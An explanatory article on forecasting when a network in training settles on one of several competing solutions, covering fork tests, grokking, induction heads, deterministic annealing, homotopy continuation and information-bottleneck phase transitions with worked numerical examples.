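# Predicting when a neural network in training commits to one of several competing solutions

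## What does it mean for a network to commit to one strategy?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Training changes the weights in many small steps until the function gives the right answers on a set of examples. Quite different settings of the weights can often achieve this. For example, a network trained to add numbers can memorize every sum in its training examples, or it can carry out the addition. Both methods give the right answers on the training examples, but only addition works on new sums. A strategy is one of these internal ways of solving the training task. A network commits to a strategy at the point in training after which nearly all possible continuations of the run end in that strategy.

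Researchers in AI safety want to predict when a network will commit to a strategy because tests on a half-trained model may reveal little about the finished one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a small amount of further training can add a new capability.

### A loss curve with two answers

Training needs a number for how wrong the network currently is, and that number is the loss. Gradient descent works out how the loss changes when each weight changes slightly, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. Most of what follows is visible in a network with a single weight w and the loss

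L(w) = (1 − w²)²/4.

The loss is zero at w = +1 and at w = −1, so the task has two equally good answers. The loss curve has a hump of height 1/4 between them, at w = 0. The curve's slope, w³ − w, is zero at the top of the hump and at both answers, so a weight that starts at exactly 0 stays there. If the steps are small, positive starting values lead to +1 and negative ones to −1. The set of starting points that lead to an answer is that answer's basin.

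The balance at 0 differs from the answers at ±1 in its curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. The curvature here is 3w² − 1, which is +2 at both answers and −1 at 0. The slope pushes a displaced weight back where the curvature is positive and further away where it is negative. A real network has millions or billions of weights, and its curvatures form a matrix called the Hessian, with a row and a column for every weight. The eigenvalues of the Hessian are the curvatures along its principal directions. A saddle is a flat point where some eigenvalues are positive and others negative, and it is stable against most disturbances but unstable against a few.

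Suppose the weight starts at 0.001 and each step moves it by a tenth of the slope. It then grows by about 10 per cent per step. After 48 steps it is still only 0.1, and the loss has fallen from 0.250 to 0.245, a change barely visible on a chart. About thirty steps later the loss is below 0.01. The loss plateaus and then drops suddenly even though the loss function is smooth and the update rule stays the same.

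Real training is also random, because the software draws the starting weights at random and shuffles the examples. A single number, the random seed, determines both. Copies of the weights saved during training are called checkpoints. For many purposes, the seed makes little difference. *PolyPythias* (2025) studied fifty training runs of small language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes, and found highly consistent training dynamics, with a few outlier runs. The interesting cases are those where training could lead to more than one outcome.

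### Two strategies worth knowing

Grokking is a late jump in a network's accuracy on unseen cases, after it has memorised the training answers. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported it in small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. One task was division modulo 97, in which whole numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. The network trained on half of all possible problems. It answered those almost perfectly within 1,000 steps, but showed very little sign of solving the other half before 100,000 steps and needed nearly a million to master them.

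The two strategies behind such a jump are known in detail for modular addition. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) analyses a transformer trained on 30 per cent of all sums modulo 113. Early in training, the network had memorised its answers. Later, it turned each number into angles at five frequencies, combined them with the trigonometric identities for sums, and read the answer off the rotation. The evidence is unusually strong for a claim about a network's internals, because deleting those five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while deleting the other 95 per cent of frequencies slightly improved it.

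The other standard example is the induction head, which copies repeated text. Language models read text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and their attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a pair of heads in different layers. The first marks each token with the token that came before it. The second, the induction head, uses those marks to find what followed the current token last time, and raises the probability of the same continuation. After "a b c a b" it favours "c", whatever the letters stand for. These heads form within a brief window early in training, when the model also improves sharply at using earlier text to predict later text. Before that, the model relies on how common each token is.

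The strategy a network uses matters most when the inputs change. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained a two-layer transformer to continue sequences drawn from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the present one. The network could identify which training chain it was seeing and use a stored table for that chain, or it could estimate the probabilities from the current sequence. Each approach had a cruder version that counted single states and a finer one that counted pairs, making four strategies, and the researchers traced a separate internal circuit for each. A network that uses stored tables predicts well on the chains it trained on and fails on new ones.

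### The fork test

The fork test checks whether a run has committed by training copies of the half-trained network with different randomness and seeing whether they end in the same strategy. Repeating the test from successive checkpoints shows how the share of copies that agree changes during training. Commitment is the point from which that share stays close to one.

The one-weight example shows how early a network can commit. If a random nudge with a standard deviation of 0.01 is added to every step, copies that start from w = 0.001 end at +1 about 52% of the time, while copies that start from w = 0.05 end there about 99% of the time. At w = 0.05, the loss has fallen by only 0.5%.

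Frankle and Carbin conjectured that a freshly initialised network contains a much sparser network that could train to full accuracy by itself, which they called the "lottery ticket hypothesis". Their method found such subnetworks in small image classifiers, but in larger ones it did no better than random pruning. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) investigated why in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and finished training the copies with different data orders and different random alterations of the images. They called this instability analysis. To compare the finished copies, they averaged the two sets of weights in 30 different proportions, along the straight line between them, and measured the error of each average. An error barrier is a rise above the mean error of the two copies. They counted a rise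 of less than two percentage points as no barrier.

Copies made at the start of training ended far apart in all but the smallest network, and midway between them the error rose to the level of random guessing. This barrier disappeared when the copies were made later: after 3 per cent of training for ResNet-20 and 1.5 per cent for VGG-16, two classifiers of small images, and after 20 per cent for the larger ResNet-50. Later copies also have less time to drift apart, which could have produced the same pattern. Frankle and colleagues therefore gave the copies of the two small-image networks a full-length training run regardless of when they had split off, and the results were indistinguishable. The sparse subnetworks reached full accuracy only when there was no barrier between their copies.

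An error barrier can separate two networks that use the same strategy. For example, (1 − w²)²/4 would be the loss of a network that multiplies its input by w twice, when the right answer is the input itself. This network computes the same thing at w = +1 and w = −1, yet a barrier of 1/4 separates them. Barez and colleagues also note that a barrier between two checkpoints suggests different mechanisms, but the absence of a barrier does not guarantee the same one. A fork test for strategies should therefore compare what the copies do on new inputs, or the mechanisms inside them, and treat barriers as a stand-in.

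The length of training also matters. Copies forked from a grokking run and inspected during the plateau would all look like memorisers, even though they would all generalise later. With a moderate number of chains, the network of Gibson and colleagues first generalised and then, with more training, switched to stored tables. "Committed" therefore always means committed under a given training recipe and up to a given end point, and every run is trivially committed at its last step. Agreement among a few copies is also limited evidence, since ten out of ten reaching the same solution is still compatible with a true share of about 75 per cent.

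Commitment need not happen at one sharp moment. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, forked small language models at several points in training and measured how much the finished copies disagreed in their predictions, compared with runs that were separate from the start. According to the curve they fitted, sharing the first half of training removes about 63 per cent of the disagreement, and sharing just the first 0.5 per cent removes about 8 per cent. The image classifiers settled early, and Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, likewise found that deliberate disturbances have their largest effect near the start. The language models, however, seem to have settled gradually. Disagreement in predictions is an average over everything a model does, so this gradual change could plausibly reflect many separate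 commitments made at different times.

### Crossing, commitment and visible change

Nothing in the one-weight example explains how a system came to be balanced at 0 in the first place. For that the curve itself has to change. Take the family of losses

L(w) = w⁴/4 − a·w²/2,

where a is a control parameter, a quantity that someone can turn up or down from outside. At a = 1 this is the earlier curve, lowered by a constant. When a is negative the curve has a single lowest point, at w = 0. When a is positive, 0 is a hump and the lowest points lie at +√a and −√a. The value a = 0 is a bifurcation: a value of the control parameter at which the number or the stability of solutions changes. The curvature at w = 0 is −a, so it shrinks to zero exactly there.

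This bifurcation is continuous because the two new solutions start at the old one and move away gradually. In an abrupt transition, the better solution appears at a distance while the old one is still stable. The system can then linger in the old solution, called a metastable state, until noise dislodges it or the solution disappears, and then it jumps. A steep drop on a training chart isn't enough to distinguish the two kinds of transition, since the 80-step run above had a steep drop without a jump.

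The crossing, commitment and visible change are easy to confuse. The crossing is when the system's current solution stops being stable, which in this example happens as *a* passes zero. Commitment is when the forks agree. Visible change is when the new strategy shows up in behaviour or test scores. If *a* rises slowly with a little noise, the balance at 0 first becomes unstable, then the weight drifts so far to one side that noise will no longer bring it back, and later the loss falls noticeably.

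Commitment does not require the occupied solution to become unstable. Adding −0.01·w tilts the curve slightly, so the lowest point slides smoothly towards the positive side as a rises and never becomes unstable. With little enough noise, the outcome is certain from the beginning.

In grokking, test accuracy can lag well behind changes in the network's internal mechanism. Nanda and colleagues divided training into memorisation, the gradual formation of the rotation mechanism, and a cleanup in which weight decay, a constant pull of all weights towards zero, removed the memorised answers. Test accuracy rose sharply during the cleanup, after the rotation mechanism had formed. Someone who watched only test accuracy would date the mechanism's formation to the wrong phase. The timing of these phases does not establish when forks of such a run would begin to agree.

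### Whether, when and which

"Predicting the transition" can mean predicting whether it will happen, when it will happen, or which solution the network will reach. Success at one of these is little evidence of success at the others. In the noisy one-weight system, started at 0.001, the weight is certain to leave the hump. The timing is predictable within limits, since in about nine runs out of ten the weight gets halfway to an answer between 25 and 65 steps after the start. But the two answers are almost equally likely, so predicting which one it will reach is barely better than guessing.

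Researchers have attempted all three on real networks. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, studied whether grokking occurs, treating it as a race between the time a transformer takes to memorise and the time it takes to generalise. They measured generalisation time on modular division, and memorisation time on random answers that take as much information to store but follow no rule. They then extrapolated both. Their fits implied that for moduli above roughly 168, no size of model would consistently show delayed generalisation. At 197 and 199, none of the sizes they tried showed it in all ten runs. Gibson and colleagues studied timing. They derived how the time at which pair-counting generalisation appears should depend on the length of the training sequences, and confirmed the relation in a standard transformer. In the same experiments, the number of different chains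 in the training data determined which strategy appeared. The network switched to stored tables when there were few chains and generalised when there were enough.

All of these statements describe a type of run, based on its settings. Someone with a particular run in progress needs a forecast for that run. The fork test is poorly suited to this because it gives a result only after the copies have finished training, but it is useful for evaluating signals that take less compute.

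### Why annealing and continuation look relevant

Two older mathematical methods describe how one solution splits into several. Deterministic annealing starts with a single blurred solution at a high artificial temperature, then lowers the temperature slowly. Theory gives the critical temperature at which that solution first splits. Homotopy continuation changes a control parameter in small steps, follows a solution as it changes smoothly with the parameter, and checks whether an eigenvalue of the Hessian reaches zero. In suitable problems, both methods locate the split by calculation before any new solution is visible.

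Something similar is possible with a trained network. In *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner (2025) raised the penalty on large weights in a small handwritten-digit classifier step by step, retraining each time from the previous solution. The error rose unevenly, with five pronounced transitions, and at each one the network lost the ability to recognise particular digits. Three networks that started from different solutions went through the same five transitions at the same penalties.

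There the experimenters controlled the parameter and let the network settle after every change. In ordinary training, the weights keep changing with no pause to let them settle, and it is not obvious which quantity, if any, corresponds to the temperature.

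## How does deterministic annealing predict when a solution splits?

Deterministic annealing is a method for sorting data into clusters. At high temperature it has a single solution, in which every cluster centre is at the same point. That solution splits when the centres move apart.

### Clustering with a temperature

The usual clustering problem is to place a fixed number of centres so as to minimise the average squared distance from each data point to its nearest centre. The standard approach, k-means, alternates between assigning every point to its nearest centre and moving every centre to the mean of its points. The average squared distance never rises, but the final arrangement depends on where the centres started. Rose (1998), in *Deterministic Annealing for Clustering, Compression, Classification, Regression, and Related Optimization Problems*, ran a method of this kind from 25 random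 starts on data drawn from six bell-shaped groups. Four runs in five got stuck at an average squared error of 12.5. The best run reached 6.4, while deterministic annealing reached 5.7 in a single run.

In k-means each point affects only the centre nearest to it, so a badly placed centre gets no pull from a distant group that needs it. Rose, Gurewitz and Fox's remedy, in 1990, was to let every point belong partly to every centre. A point x belongs to centre y_j with probability

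p(j | x) = exp(−|x − y_j|²/T) / Σ_k exp(−|x − y_k|²/T),

where T is the temperature. Suppose a point lies at squared distance 1 from one centre and 3 from another. At T = 10 it belongs to them 55 to 45 per cent, and at T = 1 the split is 88 to 12. Near T = 0 the closer centre gets everything, which is k-means again.

The exponential form comes from minimising a quantity called the free energy,

F = D − T·H.

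D is the expected squared distance between a point and its centre. H is the entropy, a measure of how uncertain the assignments are: zero when every point has one definite centre, and log k when all k centres are equally likely. A high temperature gives the entropy more weight and so favours vague assignments. For any fixed set of centres, the probabilities above are the only ones that minimise F. Putting them back into F leaves a function of the centres alone,

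F = −T · ⟨log Σ_j exp(−|x − y_j|²/T)⟩,

where the angle brackets mean an average over the data.

The algorithm computes the probabilities, moves each centre to the mean of all the data weighted by those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the centres settle. Neither step can raise F. The algorithm then lowers T slightly and starts again from the settled centres. Simulated annealing, an older method, explores by random moves and is guaranteed to find the best answer only if cooling is very slow. Deterministic annealing is so named because it replaces the random moves with averages.

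### Calculating the first split

At a high enough temperature all the centres sit at the mean of the data. To find out when that arrangement stops being stable, take two centres, measure positions from the mean, and push the centres apart to +m and −m along some direction. If s is a data point's position along that direction, the free energy becomes

F(m) = F(0) + m² − T·⟨log cosh(2ms/T)⟩.

For small z, log cosh z is close to z²/2 − z⁴/12, so for small m

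F(m) ≈ F(0) + (1 − 2v/T)·m² + (4⟨s⁴⟩/3T³)·m⁴,

where v = ⟨s²⟩ is the variance of the data along the chosen direction.

Two effects compete in the m² term. Moving the centres off the mean lengthens the average distance, which contributes the 1. But points then lean towards the closer centre, which contributes the −2v/T, and this grows as the temperature falls. The two cancel at T = 2v. Since v differs from one direction to another, the direction in which the data are most spread out gets there first. The covariance matrix records the variances of the data in all directions. Its largest eigenvalue, λ_max, is the greatest of them, and the matching eigenvector is the direction in which it occurs. The critical temperature is therefore

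T_c = 2·λ_max,

and the centres part along that eigenvector. In the terms used earlier, this is the crossing. The m⁴ term is positive, so F has the same shape as the loss w⁴/4 − a·w²/2, and the centres leave the mean gradually.

The number of centres doesn't affect the temperature at which the solution first splits. Felix Arredondo, Ucan Puc and Astengo Nouguez (2026), in *K-Means as the Zero-Temperature Limit of Normalized RBF Assignments*, derived the full Hessian for n points and k centres, with all the centres at the mean. Moving every centre together has curvature 2n/k at any temperature. Moving centres apart along an eigenvector with variance λ has curvature (2n/k)(1 − 2λ/T). Changing k only scales these curvatures, so the first one to reach zero still does so at T = 2λ_max.

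The smallest example has one data point at −1 and another at +1. The variance is 1, so the split should come at T = 2. With centres at −m and +m, the point at +1 belongs to the right-hand centre with probability 1/(1 + exp(−4m/T)). The weighted mean that defines this centre then gives the condition

m = tanh(2m/T).

The curve tanh(2m/T) has slope 2/T at the origin. When T is above 2, the slope is less than 1 and m = 0 is the only solution. When T falls below 2, two new solutions appear, one on each side of m = 0.

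| Temperature | Distance of each centre from the mean |
|---|---|
| 2 or higher | 0 |
| 1.98 | 0.17 |
| 1.8 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.96 |
| close to 0 | 1 |

When the temperature is 1 per cent below its critical value, the centres have moved about a sixth of the way to their final positions, but the free energy F is only about 0.00015 lower than if both centres had stayed at the mean. The split would be hard to see in a plot of F alone.

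### Later splits

After the first split, each cluster can split again. Rose showed that the same rule applies within each cluster, which splits when T falls to twice the largest eigenvalue of its own covariance, with each data point weighted by its probability of belonging to the cluster. Those probabilities depend on the temperature and the positions of the other centres, which both change during cooling. The condition can therefore be checked at the current temperature, but the temperatures of later splits can't be calculated in advance from the raw data alone. In his thesis, *Deterministic annealing, clustering, and optimization* (1991), Rose computed the critical value exactly for the first split and approximately for the rest.

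Four points at −3, −1, 1 and 3 show the size of the error. Their variance is 5, so the first split comes at T = 10, and the centres eventually move close to −2 and +2. If each point is assigned wholly to its nearer centre, both clusters have variance 1, and the next splits should come at T = 2. But the point at −1 still belongs slightly to the right-hand cluster, which increases that cluster's variance. Solving the equations with these partial weights puts the splits at about T = 2.22. The error shrinks quickly as the two pairs move further apart.

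Bonnaire, Decelle and Aghanim (2020), in *Cascade of Phase Transitions for Multi-Scale Clustering*, used this kind of estimate during cooling. They assigned each point to its most probable cluster and took the largest eigenvalue of each cluster's covariance as the next threshold. In artificial data with five true clusters and 25 available centres, the early splits separated the true clusters. Further cooling split centres inside individual clusters, and these later splits followed random irregularities in the sample.

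The two cases looked different in a plot of the ratio of each cluster's largest variance to the variance that the temperature imposed. When the ratio reached 1 and then fell, the centres were moving to smaller, real groups. When it passed 1 and kept rising, they were dividing a single group, so reaching a critical temperature is not by itself evidence that the data contain two separate groups. The method still found all five clusters from 30 per cent of the points or fewer. It produced no sharp splits on data spread continuously along branching lines.

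### Detecting a split in software

Computing eigenvalues is slow when the data have many dimensions, so most programs instead keep two copies of every centre, move them slightly apart at each temperature and run the algorithm until it converges. The copies merge again above the critical temperature and separate below it. *Optimization of zero-delay mappings for distributed coding by deterministic annealing* (2013) used this method to design encoders. In one encoder, the local models started as a single group, which split at a temperature of about 0.011. One of the resulting groups split at 0.009, and another split followed near 0.0006.

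The test takes many passes of the algorithm near the critical temperature. In the two-centre case, each pass multiplies a small gap between the centres by 2v/T. At 10 per cent above the critical temperature the gap shrinks by 9 per cent per pass, but at 1 per cent above it shrinks by only 1 per cent, and takes about 230 passes to shrink by nine tenths. A program that stops too early can mistake a slowly closing pair for a split. Below the critical temperature the gap also grows slowly at first, so a program that cools too fast will detect the split late.

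*Online Deterministic Annealing for Classification and Clustering* (Mavridis and Baras, 2021) adapts the method to data that arrive one point at a time. For each centre, the program keeps a running average of the probability that points belong to it and a running average of the points multiplied by that probability. Dividing the second by the first gives the centre's position, so the program doesn't need to store the data. At each temperature T, the program replaces each centre with a slightly separated pair, updates the centres until they settle, and discards duplicates and any centre that attracts almost no data. It then multiplies T by a fixed factor below 1. The factor has to be close enough to 1 that the program doesn't skip a critical temperature, but a factor closer to 1 also means more temperature steps, each with another optimisation problem to solve.

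In *Multi-Resolution Online Deterministic Annealing* (2022), the same researchers derived the split condition for a wider family of distance measures. The critical temperature is then the largest variance times a curvature that depends on the measure and equals 2 for squared distance. Later papers extend the approach beyond plain clustering. *Real-time Hybrid System Identification with Online Deterministic Annealing* (2024) uses the perturbed pairs while identifying a system from live data. *Autonomy-Aware Clustering* (2025) looks for the point where the Hessian stops being positive definite in problems where local choices can override the assigned cluster.

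### Training classifiers by annealing

This early work came closest to ordinary network training when it was extended to classifiers. In *An Information-theoretic Learning Algorithm for Neural Network Classification*, Miller, Rao and colleagues (1995) trained radial basis function networks, in which each unit responds to inputs near its own centre. Such a network computes a score for every class, and the class with the highest score is normally its output. During annealing, the researchers instead drew the class at random, with probabilities that rose exponentially with the scores. The free energy was the expected error rate minus T times the entropy of these choices. Training began with every class equally likely. The researchers then raised 1/T by 5 to 10 per cent at a time, minimising the free energy by steepest descent at each step.

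The comparison used a noisy waveform problem with 40 measurements per example, 2,500 training examples and 2,500 test examples. An annealed network with four units got 11 per cent of the training examples and 13 per cent of the test examples wrong, close to the estimated best possible error of 14 per cent. The most informative comparison is with a network trained by steepest descent without annealing, because it minimised the same expected error rate. Even with ten units and the best of five random starts, that network got 18 per cent of the training examples and 20 per cent of the test examples wrong. Better optimisation did not always improve generalisation, though. An annealed network with 30 units cut the training error to 2.8 per cent, but its test error rose to 16.7 per cent.

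In their experiments, Miller and colleagues found that much of the improvement happened at or near a critical temperature. Once past it, they could often drop the temperature straight to zero with little loss. The formula 2·λ_max gives the critical temperature for clustering by squared distance, but not for their classifiers.

Rose also reported results for multilayer perceptrons. On a task of recognising seven textures in small image patches, annealing beat standard training at every network size tried, but took roughly four to eight times as much computation. In all these experiments, the choice of class was random but the weights had definite values, which the optimiser adjusted at one temperature before moving to the next.

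### How far the forecast can be trusted

The first critical temperature, 2·λ_max, is exactly where the arrangement with all centres at the mean stops being a local minimum of F. Felix Arredondo and colleagues proved that the mean is the only stationary point when T exceeds twice the squared diameter of the data, which is usually far above 2·λ_max. Between those two temperatures, a better arrangement may already exist elsewhere, and checking the curvature at the mean cannot rule it out.

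Such rivals do occur. Rose's preferred version of the algorithm lets centres carry unequal weights, so that a small group need not count as much as a large one. In that version a new cluster can appear at a distance with zero weight and then grow, which Rose called a "mass growing" transition. Take nine data points at −1 and one at 9. The mean is 0 and the variance is 9, so the formula predicts a split at T = 18. Now add a centre with a tiny weight at 8. This lowers the free energy as soon as

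0.1·exp(80/T) + 0.9·exp(−80/T) > 1,

which happens when T falls below 80/log 9, or about 36.4. The better solution therefore exists at twice the predicted temperature, while a slightly separated pair at the mean would keep closing up until T = 18.

According to Rose, an ordinary split often follows soon after a missed transition of this kind and returns the algorithm to the best solution. He also wrote that reliably detecting all such transitions would guarantee the global optimum, but that only preliminary results existed. Mavridis and Baras likewise proved only that the algorithm reaches a locally stable solution. In practice the method does well. Rose described the results as "totally independent" of the starting configuration, and when Felix Arredondo and colleagues tested this on sixteen datasets, annealing removed the dependence in all but one. Those data stay fixed during cooling.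 If a network is learning the representations being clustered, the critical temperature changes too.

The formula also doesn't determine which way each centre moves. In the example with points at −1 and +1, the tiny initial displacement determines whether the first centre moves left and the second right, or the reverse. This is harmless because both outcomes are the same clustering with the labels swapped. The direction matters more when the symmetry of the data allows different clusterings. Four points at the corners of a square have the same variance in every direction. Two centres will part at the predicted temperature, but they can separate left from right or top from bottom, which gives different groupings with the same free energy. Stretching the square sideways by 1 per cent raises the temperature of the left-right split from T = 2 to T = 2.04, and with slow enough cooling the centres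 separate that way every time.

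## How does continuation follow solutions through a split?

Deterministic annealing changes the temperature, while homotopy continuation can change any control parameter. Continuation gradually deforms an easy problem into a hard one and follows the solution using an equation for how fast it moves as the parameter changes.

### The tracking equation

Let H(w, s) = 0 be a family of equations in which s runs from 0 to 1. The equation at s = 0 is easy to solve, and the one at s = 1 is the real problem. For example, the loss with answers at +1 and −1 has slope w³ − w, and a simple bowl with its lowest point at a has slope w − a. Blending the two slopes gives

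H(w, s) = (1 − s)(w − a) + s(w³ − w).

Each root of H is a flat point of the blended loss. If the root moves smoothly with s, then H stays at zero along the way, so H_w·(dw/ds) + H_s = 0. Here H_w is the rate at which H changes when only w changes, and H_s is the same for s. Rearranging gives the tracking equation,

dw/ds = −H_s/H_w.

In this example H_w = 1 − 2s + 3sw² and H_s = w³ − 2w + a.

A continuation program alternates between a predictor step and a corrector step. With a = 0.5, it starts at w = 0.5, where dw/ds is 0.375. The predictor follows this slope, moving s to 0.1 and w to 0.5375. The corrector then holds s fixed and applies Newton's method, which subtracts H/H_w from w. One correction gives 0.5425, accurate to four decimal places. Repeating both steps until s = 1 brings w to 1. Starting from a = −0.5 leads to w = −1 instead.

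In a network, w is a long list of weights and H_w is the Hessian, so the program solves a system of linear equations instead of doing the single division in the example. The rule fails where H_w is singular, meaning that it has a zero eigenvalue. The equations then have either no solution or infinitely many, and dw/ds is undefined.

This happens in the example when a = 0. The equation becomes w(1 − 2s + sw²) = 0, which has a root at w = 0 for every s. At that root H_w is 1 − 2s, so the root is stable until s = 1/2 and unstable afterwards. Two more roots appear beyond s = 1/2, at ±√(2 − 1/s), and reach ±1 at s = 1. A program that steps from s = 0.45 to s = 0.6 predicts w = 0, which is still a root, so it continues along w = 0 and ends at the top of the hump at s = 1. The only sign of the split is that H_w has become negative.

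### Pitchforks, folds and transcritical bifurcations

The split at s = 1/2 is a supercritical pitchfork, the same gradual kind as the first split in clustering. Its simplest equation is w³ − μw = 0, with μ as the control parameter. In a subcritical pitchfork, the side branches are unstable and exist before the old solution loses stability. When it does, no stable solution is nearby, so the system jumps.

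At a fold, also called a saddle-node, a stable and an unstable solution meet and both disappear. The simplest case is w² − μ = 0, whose roots ±√μ exist only while μ is positive. As a program follows the stable root toward μ = 0, the slope dw/dμ = 1/(2√μ) grows without limit. Past μ = 0, the corrector fails because there is no real root.

In a transcritical bifurcation, two branches cross and exchange stability. For w² − μw = 0, the branches are w = 0 and w = μ, and the larger one is stable. Both branches are straight lines, so following w along either one doesn't reveal the crossing, and a program has to check the sign of H_w to detect the exchange.

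The blended example also contains a fold, where two new roots appear near w = −0.46 at s ≈ 0.726 when a = 0.5. As s rises, one root moves to −1 and the other to 0. When they appear, the program that started at w = 0.5 has reached about w = 0.91, and the value of H_w there does not reveal them. Continuation follows only the branch it started on, so it cannot rule out competing solutions elsewhere.

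### Getting past a fold

Suppose a program starts from w = −1 at s = 1, still with a = 0.5, and lowers s. At s ≈ 0.726 the branch turns back toward larger s, so lowering s further either fails or lands on the distant root near 0.91. *Physics-informed neural networks for high-dimensional solutions and snaking bifurcations in nonlinear lattices* (2025) explains that s no longer identifies a single point on the curve there.

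Arclength continuation treats s as another unknown and measures progress by distance along the curve. In practice, according to *Bifurcation curve detection with deflation for multiparametric PDEs* (2026), programs use an approximation called pseudo-arclength, which adds the condition

ẇ·(w − w₀) + ṡ·(s − s₀) = δ,

where (w₀, s₀) is the last point, (ẇ, ṡ) is the direction of the curve at that point, and δ is the step length. At the fold ṡ is zero, so the program changes w and lets s reverse. In the example it passes the fold and returns to s = 1 at w = 0.

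The extra condition works at a fold because H_s is not zero there, so the enlarged system still has a unique solution. At the pitchfork, H_w and H_s both vanish, so the enlarged system is singular too. *Bifurcation structure and mesa pattern formation in a one-component nonlocal adhesion model* (2026) describes both situations in one model. In one setting, the program started very close to a pitchfork, where its linear system could become singular. In another, arclength continuation passed a fold, which the program detected because the control parameter reversed direction. To continue past a pitchfork, a program usually finds the eigenvector whose eigenvalue has reached zero, moves the solution slightly along it, and runs the corrector to converge to a new branch.

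### What the existence theorems assume

The implicit function theorem guarantees a unique smooth path of roots near a given root if H is smooth and H_w is non-singular there. The classical theorems for a complete path from s = 0 to s = 1 also assume that the easy problem has a single root, so that the path cannot turn back and end at s = 0, and that roots do not diverge to infinity. They further assume that the roots form smooth curves that never cross. This last condition holds with probability one if the easy problem is chosen at random. In the example, only a = 0 violates it.

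Even then, the path may turn back at folds before it reaches s = 1, and it can end at a saddle or a poor minimum. *Efficient Rigorous Continuation via Chebyshev Series Expansion I* (2026) shows how a computer can prove that a numerically computed branch exists and contains no bifurcation, but the proof too covers only that branch.

The random choice guarantees a path by removing the split. For any a other than 0, the pitchfork breaks into one continuous path and a separate pair of roots that begins at a fold, so even a tiny bias determines which branch the path follows. An exact pitchfork remains only where a symmetry rules out such a bias. Clustering has such a symmetry, because swapping the labels of two clusters changes nothing.

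### The information bottleneck

The information bottleneck is a compression problem with the same symmetry. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, looked for a short code Z for a signal X that keeps what X reveals about another variable Y. X might be recorded speech and Y its transcript. The best code minimises

I(X;Z) − β·I(Z;Y),

where the mutual information I measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. At β = 0 the best code puts every signal in one group. As β rises, keeping information about Y matters more, and the code divides the signals into more and more groups.

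The probability that signal x belongs to group z is proportional to p(z)·exp(−β·D), where D measures how much the distribution of Y given x differs from the distribution of Y given z. This resembles the assignment rule in deterministic annealing, with β in place of 1/T, except that the distance D is derived from the problem rather than chosen in advance.

The first split is easy to calculate when X and Y are fair coin flips that agree 70 per cent of the time. Let there be two groups, and let each value of X go to its own group with probability (1 + q)/2. At q = 0 the code carries no information, and at q = 1 it copies X. The equations for the best code reduce to

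q = tanh(0.4β·artanh(0.4q)).

The right-hand side has slope 0.16β at q = 0, so q = 0 is the only solution until β reaches 6.25. By β = 7, q has risen to about 0.58.

The 0.4 is the correlation between the two coins, and 6.25 is 1/0.4². Wu and Fischer (2020), in *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning*, derived the general rule: a transition occurs when

β = 1/ρ²,

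where ρ is the largest correlation that any function of X and any function of Y still have within a single group of the current code. At first there is only one group, so the data alone determine the first critical β. Later values depend on the code that has formed by then, much as later cluster splits depend on the current clusters. An exception is the case of jointly Gaussian variables, for which an earlier formula gives every critical value from the covariances.

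### Predicting transitions for image data

Wu and Fischer turned their rule into a forecasting procedure. They trained one ordinary classifier to estimate the probability of each label for each image. From these estimates they computed the best code at some β, calculated 1/ρ² for that code, used the result as the next β, and repeated until β and 1/ρ² agreed. They then raised β slightly to search for the next transition. On a small artificial dataset with three values for each variable, the procedure found both transitions exactly.

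They then compared the forecasts with networks trained on an approximate version of the objective. For four classes of handwritten digits with deliberately noisy labels, the procedure predicted three transitions. The first two closely matched the values of β at which networks began to recognise another class, but networks learned the last class at a lower β than predicted. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the procedure predicted nine transitions. It accurately predicted the β at which learning began but seemed to miss some later transitions. The CIFAR-10 results are weaker evidence than the digit results because the researchers identified the observed transitions by eye, and because four of the nine predictions fell between β = 1 and β = 1.21, so close together that a near match could easily be chance.

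Each value of β in these experiments had its own network, trained from a fresh random start. The procedure therefore forecast which values of β would produce a network that recognises a given class, but not when a network would learn that class during training.

### Following the code as β changes

*The Information Bottleneck's Ordinary Differential Equation* (Agmon, 2023) applied the tracking equation to the bottleneck. The standard algorithm updates the code repeatedly until it stops changing, so the best code is a root of the equation "code minus updated code = 0". Differentiating this equation shows how the code moves with β. On the two-coin problem, halving the step size halved the error when the program used the predictor alone, and cut it to about a quarter when the program also ran one update of the standard algorithm after each prediction.

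Smaller steps were not always safer. With 20 or 100 steps, the program overshot the bifurcation at 6.25 and merged the two groups a little late. With 1,200 steps, it landed so close to the bifurcation that the computed derivative was about 100,000 times larger than at the start, and a single step could have taken it far from the solution it was following. For such cases, Agmon added a rule that merges the two fastest-moving groups and lets the standard algorithm restore accuracy.

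The program also runs backwards, from high β to low. In that direction groups merge or shrink to nothing, and the program can detect this in advance because it is already tracking those groups. The forward direction corresponds to waiting for a new structure to form. There, a new group can grow from zero weight, as in the "mass growing" transitions that Rose described. The equations for the existing groups can't predict this, and adding an empty group doesn't help unless its position is already roughly right.

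### Are all the splits pitchforks?

Parker and Dimitrov (2022), in *Symmetry-Breaking Bifurcations of the Information Bottleneck and Related Problems*, concluded that when identical groups separate, the bifurcation is always a pitchfork. Their proof uses the freedom to relabel groups to show that the quadratic terms needed for a transcritical bifurcation cancel. The only other type they expect is a fold.

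Agmon agrees about splits in which the best code changes continuously, but gives counterexamples in which it jumps. In the simplest, X and Y determine each other exactly, so I(X;Z) equals I(Z;Y) for every code and the objective becomes (1 − β)·I(X;Z). The best code carries no information when β is below 1 and copies X completely when β is above 1, and every code is equally good at exactly 1. Both solutions exist on both sides of β = 1, and only their ranking changes. Agmon likens this to a transcritical bifurcation, although the two solutions never meet.

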